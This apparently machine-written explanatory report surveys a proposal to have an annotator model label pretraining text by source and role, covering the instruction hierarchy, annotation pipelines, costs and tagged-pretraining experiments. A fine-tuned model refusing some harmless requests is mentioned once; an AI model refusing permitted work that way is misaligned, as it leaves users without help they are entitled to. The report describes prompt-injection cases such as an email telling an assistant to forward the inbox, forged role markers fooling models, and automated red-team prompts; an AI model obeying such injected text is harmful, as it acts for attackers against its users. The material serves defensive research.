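# Using language models to label pretraining text by source and role

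## What relabelling is and why it is proposed

Relabelling is a proposal to have an existing language model label the text used to pretrain a new one. The existing model would label each passage by source and role, for example as an instruction, a quotation, or text from an unchecked source, and the new model would learn from the labelled text. The aim is for the new model to already be able to tell speakers apart when its training as an assistant begins, so that it obeys the people it works for and treats an order inside a web page or an email as information.

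The existing model, which labels the text, is called the annotator model. A span is a stretch of text that gets one label. A role marker is any signal that indicates a span's role to the new model, such as a tag in the text, a reserved item in the vocabulary or a vector added to every token.

### Pretraining, post-training and chat roles

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, without being told what any passage is for. Models acquire most of their knowledge at this stage, according to *FineInstructions* (2026), a study of synthetic training data, and it also takes most of the computing power and time. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using a far smaller set of example conversations and, usually, reinforcement learning. According to *Steerable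 by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the final 1% of training tokens is left for alignment and control.

Each part of those example conversations has a fixed name. The system message comes from an application's developer and sets the application's rules. User messages come from the person typing. Assistant messages are the model's replies, and tool messages hold what the model fetches, such as search results, files, emails or program output.

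The model receives these parts as a single string of tokens. A set of formatting rules called a chat template joins the messages and puts a marker in front of each one. The marker contains a special token, which only the system can insert. If a web page spells out the characters of a special token, the software that cuts text into tokens turns them into several ordinary tokens. The true role of any passage can therefore always be recovered by finding the nearest special token before it and reading the role name that follows that token. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer, the standard design for language models, needs only two layers to do this.

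*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the role markers in a language model's input back to a workaround by users. Early models would often answer an arithmetic question with another arithmetic question, since that is a plausible way for the text to continue. Users got around this by writing their prompts as scripts, with a name before each speaker's line. Developers later replaced the typed names with markers that users could not change, and added more roles as engineering needs came up. Nobody planned the markers as a security boundary, and the paper argues that they now serve too many purposes. They signal how far to trust a passage, whether it might be hostile, whose voice it is in and what sort of text should come next.

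### Prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read out the latest email. The email proposes a meeting at ten, but it also contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the model forwards the inbox, a prompt injection has succeeded. In this kind of attack, someone places instructions in content the model reads so that it obeys the attacker. Security researchers call the attack indirect when the instruction arrives through a third party's text, as here, and direct when the user types it.

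The email example comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy*, the 2024 OpenAI paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues that named the standard remedy. They argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave a developer's system message the same priority as text from strangers. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Under the instruction hierarchy, system messages take precedence over user messages, and user messages over third-party content.

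Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranking instruction aligned if it fits the goals of the higher-ranking ones, in which case the model should follow it. For example, a car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks. A misaligned instruction conflicts with those goals or is unrelated to them, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. For web pages and other tool outputs, the researchers used a simpler rule and treated every instruction as misaligned.

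They taught the rule by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on synthetic examples. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For indirect injections, they trained a second model to plant distracting instructions in search results, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as though the planted text were absent. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, rose by over 30% even though the training data contained none. The trained model also refused some harmless requests.

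All of this happened after pretraining. Developers have built on it since, but in October 2026 Edelman and colleagues could still fool every current model they tried with tool outputs that imitated a user.

### Provenance, role and trust

The phrase "the right speaker" conflates three properties of a span of text. A provenance label records where the span came from, a role label records what it does in its context, and a trust label records how much authority its instructions should have.

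| Where the sentence appears | Provenance | Role | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types it to the assistant | User | Instruction to the model | Forward the message |
| A manager's email to staff, which the user wants summarised | Manager, through the mail tool | Instruction to human readers | Report it |
| A security bulletin about chain letters | Bulletin's publisher | Quotation | Treat it as an example |
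| A system message listing phrases to flag as spam | Developer | Quotation | Flag it in incoming mail |

In the last row, the developer has the highest authority in the conversation, but the sentence contains nothing to obey. A scheme that recorded only the source would get this case wrong.

The second row also needs a distinction between orders to people and orders to machines. In *CommandSans* (2025), which describes a filter for tool outputs, annotators label only instructions aimed at an AI and leave an email's instructions to its human recipient unmarked. Quotation requires a different skill, handling an instruction without acting on it. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) trains a model to do this by having it copy out text that contains an injected command.

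A text's role does not determine how much the model should trust it either. A tool message may hold the result of a calculation, which the model should rely on, or a page written by a stranger. Charles Ye, first author of the role-confusion work, wondered in a LessWrong discussion of it (posting as charlescye) whether security and source should become separate roles. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) ties trust to a source's standing, not its content. A source of lower standing may inform an answer but may not override a source of higher standing.

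Trust is difficult to label in pretraining text because a web page has no developer or user to rank it against. An annotator can tell that a forum post gives its readers orders, but how far a future assistant should heed the post depends on a conversation that has not happened yet. Trust is closer to a policy that the developer has to choose than to a property, like role or provenance, that an annotator might read off the page.

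### The argument for acting during pretraining

A model reading unlabelled text still has to work out what kind of text it is reading. Castillo and colleagues write this down for an imaginary corpus with two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. The model's prediction is a weighted sum over the possible sources:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far)

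The second factor is the model's guess about the source, which is based only on the text. A few sentences in the style of a Reddit post will shift this guess, so whoever writes the text controls it. If the developer supplies the source as a separate input, the prediction no longer depends on this guess.

The case for relabelling concerns speakers rather than sources. Web text has no uniform role markers. A novel, a court transcript and a forum thread each indicate who is talking in a different way, and often only the wording does so. A model trained almost entirely on such text should become very good at recognising speakers by style. When post-training introduces markers, the model can already identify speakers without them, and Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs the markers when the two conflict.

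Ordinary post-training does little to make the model switch cues. In clean conversations, text with a user marker also reads like something a user would write, so either cue gives the right answer. Edelman and colleagues show this precisely with a small transformer that has an adjustable weight on forged markers. On any conversation without forgeries, every value of that weight produces identical internal states and role judgements, so training on such conversations cannot favour the safe value over the unsafe one.

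The same team pretrained a toy model on invented conversations, 90% of which had no separators, while the other 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens. They then tuned it on conversations with proper special tokens. The model scored almost perfectly on clean data, but it mistook user-like text inside a tool message for user text, and it attended to nearby content rather than the markers. Further training on examples where style and marker disagreed fixed this, but the model then relied on markers without distinguishing real special tokens from imitations. The simulation, which used made-up vocabularies, reproduces the problem but does not test whether labels in pretraining would solve it.

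In the LessWrong discussion, Ye (charlescye) argued that role behaviour comes largely from pretraining, before any instruction tuning, and that if a model has already learned the correlates there, "it would be difficult to override it later." Another participant replied that an unforgeable channel for roles already exists, and that the hard part is getting the model to assign authority by reading it. Because pretraining determines whether style or the role marker is the easier cue to use, this participant suggested entrenching the marker in pretraining, then using post-training examples where marker and style disagree to make the model depend on the marker.

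The same participant cautioned that this training teaches a model to identify speakers, which is different from respecting the limits of each speaker's authority. The mismatched cases would therefore have to show the model declining the injected instruction. One could check the result by removing the role signal inside the trained model and seeing whether its obedience changes.

All this is a hypothesis. Ye wrote "I suspect", and no experiment accompanied the training plan. The nearest support is a study of a different behaviour. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that the timing of safety data within pretraining affects how well safe behaviour survives later fine-tuning. With standard sampling, starting after roughly 20% of pretraining worked best. Starting at the very beginning was best only with another decoding method, SafeBeam. These results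 make it plausible that pretraining leaves lasting habits, but they aren't direct evidence about habits of recognising speakers.

The argument's premise about web text is less true than it was. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes modern corpora as consisting largely of role-structured conversations, such as chat logs and records of agents at work. That is probably an overstatement for web-scale pretraining, but charlescye also presumed that models now see many chat markers before any instruction tuning. This early exposure may not help, because markers in scraped logs normally reach the model as ordinary text. It could therefore teach the model to accept the same imitations an attacker would type.

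The other complication is that a label has to add information that the context lacks. Castillo and colleagues show that conditioning on labels lowers the best achievable prediction loss by the mutual information I(Y; F | C), which measures how much the label F reveals about the coming text Y beyond what the context C does. If the style of a passage already makes the speaker clear, that quantity is close to zero, and next-token prediction barely trains the model to use the label. Labels would matter most where the wording doesn't show the role, as with an unmarked quotation or the opening words of a new speaker. Castillo's team had the same problem with their own labels and spliced documents together to make the text less predictable from context. A developer may therefore have to rearrange a corpus as well as label it faithfully.

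### Alternatives and the nearest attempts

Relabelling has three main rivals:

- Fine-tuning alone keeps pretraining as it is, gives untrusted data a message role of its own and trains the model on simulated attacks, as *SecPO* (2026) does.
- Changes to the architecture build the distinction into the network, for instance through the role vectors that Panickssery and Ackerman (2025), in *Role embeddings making authorship more salient to LLMs*, propose.
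- Filters and controls outside the model strip suspicious instructions before the model reads them, or, in Shkolnikov's design, leave the choice of any outside action to ordinary code that consults only trusted inputs.

Supporters of architectural defences argue against relying on training of any kind. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented while instructions and data share one representational space without enforced separation. If the proof holds, relabelled text in a standard transformer could lower the rate of successful attacks but could never guarantee safety. Relabelling can still be combined with other methods, and the plan from the LessWrong discussion already assumes additional fine-tuning.

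As of December 2026, no published experiment has carried out the whole proposal. The closest is a three-billion-parameter model that Castillo and colleagues pretrained with a control channel that the text cannot write to. They filled the channel with labels computed from a second model's internal activations. These labels use 844 groups of semantic features to describe the meaning of the upcoming text, but they do not record who is speaking or with what authority. The tests measured how firmly the channel steers the model towards a concept, not whether the model follows the instruction hierarchy. The team estimates that labelling enough text to pretrain the model without repeating any would take about half as much computing power as the pretraining run, which may be one reason nobody has gone further.

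Other papers each cover one part of relabelling. *propella-1* (2026) provides over three billion model-made annotations of pretraining documents, covering properties such as quality, audience and subject. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), a model tags each chunk of pretraining text, and the suggested tags include topic and style. *LLMON* (2026) separates instructions from data in a corpus of up to 2.9 billion tokens, but only in post-training.

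Two pieces have also proposed versions of this idea. A forum post, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, recommended marking every sentence in a training set as good or bad, then blocking the "bad" tag during generation. *Inoculate Everything*, an essay from 2026, is closer to relabelling. It proposes opening every training document with a description such as "untrusted pretraining document", followed by a separator token that no user could type. This description would cover the whole document, whereas relabelling would mark the spans inside it. The essay reports no experiment.

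No one has tested relabelling as a whole, so the case for it depends on how its parts perform. The first question is whether tags in pretraining change what a model does, and whether the change survives post-training. The second is whether labels made by a model are accurate enough to learn from, since a quotation marked as an instruction would teach the new model to treat quoted text as instructions. The third is whether a model trained on its predecessor's labels repeats the predecessor's faults.

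## How a corpus is labelled: schemes, annotators and costs

A labelling pipeline turns raw web pages into training text in which each passage is labelled. Developers already run such pipelines over trillions of tokens to label text by things like topic and quality. Labelling by source and role would need much the same pipeline with a different set of labels.

### A forum post that quotes an email

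Suppose a tenant writes this on a housing forum:

> Has anyone else had this email from the letting agent?
>
> "Please pay this month's rent into the new account. Our accountant told us on Monday: 'Delete the old bank details.'"
>
> Don't reply to it until you have phoned the office.

| Span | Provenance | Role | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone else had this email... | Tenant | Question | Forum readers |
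| Please pay this month's rent... | Agent, according to the tenant | Quoted instruction | Tenants |
| Our accountant told us on Monday | Agent, according to the tenant | Quoted report | Tenants |
| Delete the old bank details | Accountant, according to the agent, according to the tenant | Instruction inside two quotations | Agent's staff |
| Don't reply to it until... | Tenant | Instruction | Forum readers |

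None of the three instructions in the post is for an AI model. An assistant that summarises the thread should report that the tenant advises phoning the office and that the agent wants the rent paid into a new account.

A trust label alone would capture almost none of this. All five spans come from the same web page, so they would all be labelled "untrusted". If every page in the corpus gets that label, the label has zero entropy and the model can learn nothing from it. Grading websites by reliability would add some variation between pages, but the tenant, the agent and the accountant would still share one grade.

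"Untrusted" also combines two questions, whether to believe a text and whether to obey it. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, encountered this problem in models that grade answers. They put the answer being graded in a tool message, which has the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy. They expected this to make the graders harder to manipulate, but attacks succeeded more often in 29 of 60 comparisons and less often in only one. They suspect that models learn to rely on tool results because search results and program outputs are usually correct. They conclude that a message's role has to convey both its source and its trust level, and conveys neither well.

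Gros and Gleave suggest separating "executable" tool results, such as a to-do file that the user has asked an agent to work through, from "non-executable" ones. As with trust, an annotator could not apply this distinction to pretraining text.

### Choosing the labels and finding the spans

The first step is to write definitions that different annotators would apply in the same way. The *propella-1* team spent about two weeks on a rubric of roughly 8,000 words. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a typical cycle, in which developers label a held-out sample, inspect the results by hand, collect the recurring mistakes and revise the definitions and examples. A rubric for roles would have to specify whether a recipe step, a song lyric or a line of dialogue in a novel counts as an instruction.

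Each kind of label should also add information that the others lack. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a web corpus from Essential AI, tests this with normalised mutual information, which is 0 for independent categories and 1 for fully redundant ones. The labels from its large annotator averaged 0.079. The same test would show whether a trust label merely repeats the provenance label.

Next, the pipeline has to divide up the documents. Atlas, the labelling system in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), joins consecutive sentences until a chunk reaches 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. The whole forum post is shorter than that, so all three speakers would share one chunk and one set of labels. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* splits documents at blank lines instead, which would separate the email from the tenant's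 comments, but its annotator is given each piece alone. Without the tenant's opening question, the email looks like a direct request. Role labels need exact boundaries and an annotator that reads the surrounding text.

A generative model has no built-in way to point at part of its input. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, compare three ways round this:

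- The model copies out the whole text with tags around the relevant spans. This takes at least as many output tokens as the text has, and models tend to correct typos as they copy.
- The model gives the start and end position of each span. This is cheap, but models are poor at counting characters.
- The model repeats the words of each span, and software searches for them. This fails when the same words occur twice.

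Copying with tags was the most reliable method across four tasks, including finding names and translation errors. A version of the third method that prevents the model from writing anything absent from the source was competitive and used fewer tokens. For a pretraining corpus, software should take only the tag positions from the annotator's copy and insert the tags into the original, so that the annotator's small corrections don't become training data.

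Semin and colleagues assume that spans do not overlap, but nested quotations do. The accountant's sentence lies inside the agent's email, which lies inside the tenant's post. If the pipeline keeps only the innermost label, it loses the fact that the accountant's words are second-hand. If it keeps only the outermost, it attributes the accountant's command to the tenant. The pipeline has to store all the enclosing labels in order, so that it records who is quoting whom.

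### What the page already records

Some labels do not need a model, because a short program can read the relevant information. The crawler stores the address of each page. Forum software usually identifies the author of each post in the page's HTML and puts quotations in a block-quote element. A pasted email may keep its "From" and "Subject" lines.

Much of this information is lost before the text reaches a training corpus. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, traces the losses to choices that developers made for other reasons. The builders of C4, an early web corpus, kept only lines ending in terminal punctuation, which removed nearly all headings. The same rule would remove most usernames and "From" lines, so in the forum example the command would remain without the evidence of who is speaking.

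Developers of later corpora often chose extraction software for its speed or for how much text it kept. FineWeb's developers ran their extractor in its default plain-text mode, which drops the marks on headings but keeps those on lists. The Llama 3 team removed all Markdown marks because they made a model trained mainly on web data perform worse. This rule also removes the angle bracket that Markdown puts at the start of each line of a quotation.

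As Freeburg points out, a developer can delete markup from a stored corpus but cannot restore it without the source. Anyone relabelling an existing corpus would have to go back to the raw HTML or let the annotator infer from the wording which passages are quotations.

Surviving markup can also mislead. The page address is reliable because the crawler recorded it, but the tenant pasted in the email's "From" line, which anyone could have typed. The pipeline should record how it obtained each label, or the new model may learn to give a typed header as much weight as a recorded address.

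### From a large annotator to a small classifier

A capable model can label text whose source or role isn't clear from the markup, but running it over a whole corpus is expensive. Developers usually have it label a sample and then train a much smaller model to reproduce its labels.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with exact spans, although for a different purpose. Its model looks facts up in a database instead of memorising them, so the training text needs a mark around every fact. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label a small seed set, then used those labels to train an encoder, a network that reads a text and classifies its tokens. The encoder marks each token as the beginning of a fact, inside one or outside. It returns positions in the original document, so it cannot alter the text. A second small model wrote a question to go with each fact. The team applied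 this pipeline to 90 billion tokens of web text.

To check the labels, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review 790 of them from 25 Wikipedia articles, and they looked through several articles themselves. The pipeline found 97.4% of the facts, and 89.1% of its labels marked real facts. About a fifth of the 189 faulty labels covered too little or too much text. In quotations, such an error assigns one speaker's words to another.

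Human checks tend to be small. For DataMan, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had five people rate 20 documents, and GPT-4 agreed with the majority over 95% of the time. Half the documents came from a highly rated set and half from a poorly rated one, so there were few difficult cases. A small random sample would be even less informative about roles, because quoted commands are probably rare. If one span in a thousand contains a quoted command, a sample of 50 spans will almost always contain none. A team checking role labels could gather a minimum number of examples for each label, as Madsen and colleagues did to handle a similar imbalance in their training data.

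The large annotator must also format its output consistently. Madsen and colleagues chose Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, because smaller ones got stuck in loops or returned the wrong number of fields. With 44 million chunks to label, a 1% failure rate would have spoiled the labels for 440,000 of them.

Essential AI's figures show what distillation gains and loses. The company trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to imitate one with 32 billion, which made labelling 50 times faster. It measured agreement with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a version of Cohen's kappa:

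κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On random web pages, the large model scored 0.74 on average and the small one 0.71. For errors left over from text extraction, one of the categories, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.27. Scores for role labels could fall similarly if the labels depend on small cues, such as a stray "wrote:" before a quotation.

### How labels enter training

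The simplest method is a header, a line before the document that names its source or type. It adds only a few tokens but cannot mark individual spans. Training software also cuts long documents into windows, which separates the header from most of the text. By Freeburg's count, *Moby-Dick* takes up 35 windows of 8,192 tokens, and a header would appear only in the first unless the software repeated it.

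Inline tags go around each span and can nest, which solves the problem of the accountant's sentence. If they are ordinary text, the model's vocabulary does not have to change, but web pages can contain the same tags. A rough imitation of a tag might work as well as an exact copy if models read role tags the way they read structural lines such as chapter titles. Freeburg found that five base models predicted prose less well when the structural lines before it were removed, but that writing those lines in a different notation made no measurable difference.

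Special tokens can nest too, and a web page cannot reproduce them as long as the pipeline handles the text properly. Atlas, for example, tokenizes each chunk with special tokens switched off, then adds its own end-of-chunk token. A pair of special tokens around a 50-token span adds 4% to its length. The model still has to carry the role from the opening token to every word in the span, and it may instead infer the role from the wording, as Edelman and colleagues' toy model did.

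A vector added to each token, as Panickssery and Ackerman propose, removes the need to carry the role forward. The input at position t becomes

x_t = E(token_t) + R(role_t)

where E holds the usual vector for each vocabulary item and R holds one learned vector for each role. The text gets no longer, and cutting it into windows does no harm. A web page cannot set R by spelling out a tag. For nested quotations, adding up the vectors of all the enclosing spans would not be enough, because a sum loses their order. R would need a separate vector for each role at each depth. The developer must also supply a role for every token when the model is in use, including the tokens it writes itself.

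With any of these methods, the developer must also decide whether the model should learn to predict the labels. Ordinary pretraining penalises the model for errors on every token. To leave some tokens out, the developer changes the loss to

L = − Σ log p(x_t | x_<t), summed over every position t outside M

where M is the set of positions that the model reads but does not have to predict. Feldman and colleagues do this selectively. Their model has to predict the token that opens a fact, because producing it triggers a database search. The fact and the closing token are in M, since the database supplies one and software adds the other.

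The model learns how text depends on a role even if all role labels are in M, but it gets direct practice at predicting roles only if labels are outside M. Predicting an opening tag means predicting who will speak next, while predicting a tag placed after the span would mean classifying the text before it. Either skill might help a model label new documents, but its predictions would rely on style, which is the weakness that relabelling is supposed to fix. A model that has learned to predict role tokens may also write them in its own replies, so the surrounding software would have to block them.

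Madsen and colleagues keep their labels out of the text altogether. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to predict the Atlas labels as an extra task. A module near the end of the network estimates which labels apply to each token. It splits the model's internal state into vectors for those labels, vectors for concepts that have no label, and a remainder, and the model chooses each word from their sum. The labels describe whole chunks, so training compares them with the probability that label c applies to at least one token:

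p(c in chunk) = 1 − Π (1 − p(c at token t))

Steerling learns by filling in hidden tokens, and the product runs over the hidden tokens in the chunk. This works for topics but would be too vague for roles, because a label meaning "contains a quoted command" would count as correctly predicted even if the model attached it to the tenant's own advice. Early in training, the software feeds in the true labels in place of the model's estimates, then does so less often as training continues. In use, the model has only its estimates. These are enough to show developers the concepts behind an output and let them adjust those concepts, which is Steerling's purpose, but a model that estimated roles this way would still be guessing them from the text.

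In any scheme that relies on supplied labels, some labels may also be missing once the model is in use. The software around an assistant can identify which tool fetched a document, but not which sentences in it are quotations. A model pretrained with quotation labels would have to work without them unless the developer ran the small classifier on every incoming document.

### Corpora with model-made labels

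Atlas covers 1.5 trillion tokens in about 11 billion chunks. Most of its labels came from free-form tags that Mistral Small wrote for a sample of 44 million chunks. Software grouped the 14 million different tags by similarity, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. With some fixed lists added, the final set has 33,732 labels, of which about 33,606 describe content, 80 describe tone, 38 record references to demographic groups and eight are "alignment-relevant". A model with 0.6 billion parameters then labelled the full corpus.

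An AI judge rated the small model's labels for relevance on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for the labels the model had learned from. A score of 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present, and the team counted it as a success.

The "purpose" tags in *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) come closest to labelling roles. For example, a passage on Mesopotamian myth is tagged "educational-information" and "mythological-summary". These tags describe what a passage is for, but not whether the words are the writer's own or quoted from someone else.

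For DataMan, Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4 why some documents were unusually easy or hard for a language model to predict, and turned its answers into 14 quality ratings, such as accuracy, coherence and originality. They added 15 subject domains and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to assign all the labels, which it did with an average accuracy of nearly 80%. The model then labelled 447 billion tokens. They used the labels only to select documents and did not add them to the training text. A language model trained on the documents with the highest overall rating did better than one trained on 50% more text chosen at random.

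| Work | Amount labelled | Unit | What the labels cover | Nearest to a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | 1.5 trillion tokens | Chunk | Content, tone, demographic references, alignment | Purpose |
| Peng and colleagues | 447 billion tokens | Document of up to 1,024 tokens | Quality and domain | None |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 24 trillion tokens | Document | Subject, page type, complexity, quality | Page type |
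| *propella-1* | Over 3 billion documents | Document | 18 properties, including audience and safety | Content type |
| Feldman and colleagues | 90 billion tokens | Exact span | Facts | None |

None of these are role labels. *propella-1* also mentions HPLT 3.0, a multilingual corpus with labels for kinds of writing such as "narrative" and "instructional", but those labels describe whole documents. An assistant should treat an instructional page differently from a news report that quotes its instructions, and should treat the quoted sentences in that report differently from the rest. These corpora show that coarse labelling is practical at more than a trillion tokens and that labelling exact spans is practical at about a tenth of that, but nobody has yet combined exact spans with role labels.

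### What a trillion tokens would cost

The estimates below assume that an hour on any GPU costs $2, and they scale with that price. They also assume documents average about 1,017 tokens, as in *Essential-Web v1.0*, so a trillion tokens is roughly 983 million documents. The teams measured the speeds themselves. *propella-1* processes about 1,056 tokens of text per document, not counting its 800-token prompt. The estimates exclude storage, staff and failed runs.

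| Annotator | Speed per GPU | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, long answers | 1.4 documents a second | 195,000 | $390,000 |
| 4 billion parameters, *propella-1* | 27 documents a second | 9,800 | $20,000 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, short answers | 70 documents a second | 3,900 | $7,800 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, classification only | 189 documents a second | 1,400 | $2,900 |

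These figures are for labelling whole documents, and labelling exact spans would cost more. The 32-billion-parameter model wrote 791 tokens per document. Copying out each document with tags would take at least 1,017 tokens, which would raise the total to about 250,000 GPU-hours, or $500,000, if GPU time grows in proportion to output.

A distilled span classifier would be far cheaper, even with the cost of its training labels included. Essential AI found that training on 12 billion tokens gave about the same agreement as training on the 82 billion it used. Tagging 12 billion tokens with the large model would take about 3,000 GPU-hours. Running the small classifier over the full trillion would add 1,400 if labelling every token in a document is as fast as labelling the document as a whole, which is plausible because both take a single pass through the text. The total would be about $9,000,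 and training the classifier would add little.

Commercial frontier models cost more. Peng and colleagues paid $13,858 for a 2024 version of GPT-4 to label 35,700 documents averaging 810 tokens. At that rate, labelling a trillion tokens would have cost about $480 million. If a model charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, having it read a trillion tokens and write them all back out with tags would cost at least $12 million. Using the frontier model only for the 12 billion tokens of training data would reduce this to about $144,000.

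For comparison, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens would need 4.8 × 10²² operations, or about 33,000 GPU-hours at 400 trillion operations a second. Tagging the whole corpus with the 32-billion-parameter annotator would take over seven times as many GPU-hours as the pretraining, while the distilled route would add about 13%. The compute needed for labelling does not depend on the size of the new model, so for a model ten times larger the distilled route would add just over 1%. If roles proved too subtle for the smallest classifier, using one the size of *propella-1* would bring the cost of the distilled route to about $26,000.

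## Pretraining experiments that mark harmful or low-quality text

Several teams have trained models on text with harmful or low-quality passages marked. These experiments test whether tags in pretraining have a lasting effect on a model, though the marks do not identify speakers.

### Good and bad tags

In conditional training, a developer adds a descriptive tag to each piece of training text, and the model learns what sort of text goes with each tag. Later, the developer supplies the tag for the sort of text they want. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with ordinary pretraining and four alternatives, including deleting the worst documents.

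The researchers tried to reduce offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. They automatically scored every sentence of prose or line of code in the training text. For offensive language, a classifier estimated how likely the text was to be toxic. For the other two tasks, software counted pieces of personal information or style violations per character. Segments that scored well enough to meet a threshold got a "good" special token in front of them and the others got a "bad" one, except for about 1% of all segments, which were left untagged. Leaving these untagged slightly improved the model's general ability.

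If c_i is the tag for segment x_i, training maximises

log p(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, …, c_n, x_n)

The model therefore had to predict the tags as well as the text. To generate text, the team prompted the model with a "good" tag. For offensive language and personal information, they also set the probability of both tags to zero so that the model could not generate a "bad" tag and continue from it. The forum post *How to Control an LLM's Behavior* recommended essentially this scheme.

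The models were tiny, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training text. The average toxicity score over 4,096 samples was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with tags. The tagged models were also slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse at writing working code. Deleting bad documents also reduced unwanted output, and for code style it worked better than tagging. But for personal information and code, it moved the model's predictions further from GPT-3's than any other method did, and the team used closeness to GPT-3 as its main measure of ability.

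Tagging individual segments worked substantially better than tagging whole documents, which supports the case for labelling spans. Starting early also helped. The model's final personal-information score was 0.0013 with tags throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with tags from the halfway point, and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. Introducing tags late also meant adding two new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary, which made the model noticeably worse for the next 100 million tokens.

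Korbak and colleagues used the same scorers to tag the training text and to grade the results. A low score therefore means that the model learned which text the scorer rates as offensive, including any errors in those ratings.

They also had another language model write prompts to provoke bad output, over ten rounds, with each round building on the most successful earlier prompts. Each prompt was placed after the "good" tag. For offensive language and personal information, the tagged models' average scores were up to ten times lower than those of ordinary models, but they kept rising with each round. The most effective prompt for offensive language drew an average toxicity score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the tagged one. For personal information, the most effective prompt drew a higher score from the tagged model (0.058) than from the ordinary one (0.036). The tag generally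 reduced bad output, but the text after it could still provoke some. An injected instruction would work against a role marker in the same way.

### A warning token and a search that avoids it

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined tags with filtering and rewriting to pretrain models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored web text for harm from 0 to 5, and the team used the higher score. A language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the risks. Text that scored 4 or 5 became the basis for dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and for "moral education" articles on why such requests are harmful.

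The tag was a special token that marked potentially unsafe content. Software inserted copies of it at random positions in text scored as unsafe and never in safe text. The number of copies was 5% of the text's length, and rates of 3% and 10% gave worse results. Because the positions were random, the token indicated that the surrounding text was unsafe but not where the unsafe part began or ended.

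The model learned to predict the warning token, and a decoding method called SafeBeam makes use of this. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate continuations and extends each of them one token at a time. SafeBeam adds a check after each extension:

1. It looks up the probability that the warning token would come next in each candidate.
2. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities.
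3. It keeps the likeliest of the remaining candidates and extends those.

Maini and colleagues measured attack success rate, which here means the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. After safety training, every model's rate was close to zero. The differences appeared only when the team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which is harmless but tends to wear away safety training. They built up the pretraining data in steps:

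| Pretraining | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning token and SafeBeam added | About 8% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe, perhaps because it never learned to recognise harmful material. Rewriting, refusals and moral education brought the rate down to 20%, about 19 percentage points lower than with unmodified text. Adding the warning token and SafeBeam to complete the system lowered it by another 12 points, but this sequence does not show how much each of the two contributed.

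The team also compared putting the warning token in pretraining with adding it only during instruction tuning. The success rate was about 8% with the token in pretraining and 30% with the later addition. The early tags probably don't explain the whole gap, because the second model had standard pretraining and so seems to have missed the rewritten text and refusals as well. Those alone accounted for nearly 19 points in the table. For the models pretrained with the token, the team also included some tagged examples in instruction tuning so that the token would keep its meaning.

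SafeBeam also differs from relabelling because it acts on the model's own estimate of whether unsafe text is coming, not on a label from the developer. A version for roles would have the same weakness as Steerling-8B's estimates, since the model would still have to estimate the role from the text.

### When to introduce the marks

Several of the same researchers then tested different starting points for safety interventions in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretraining models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained on the full mixture of rewritten text, refusals and tagged unsafe text from the start. Two others were trained on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, then on the full mixture. A fourth was trained on only safe text throughout.

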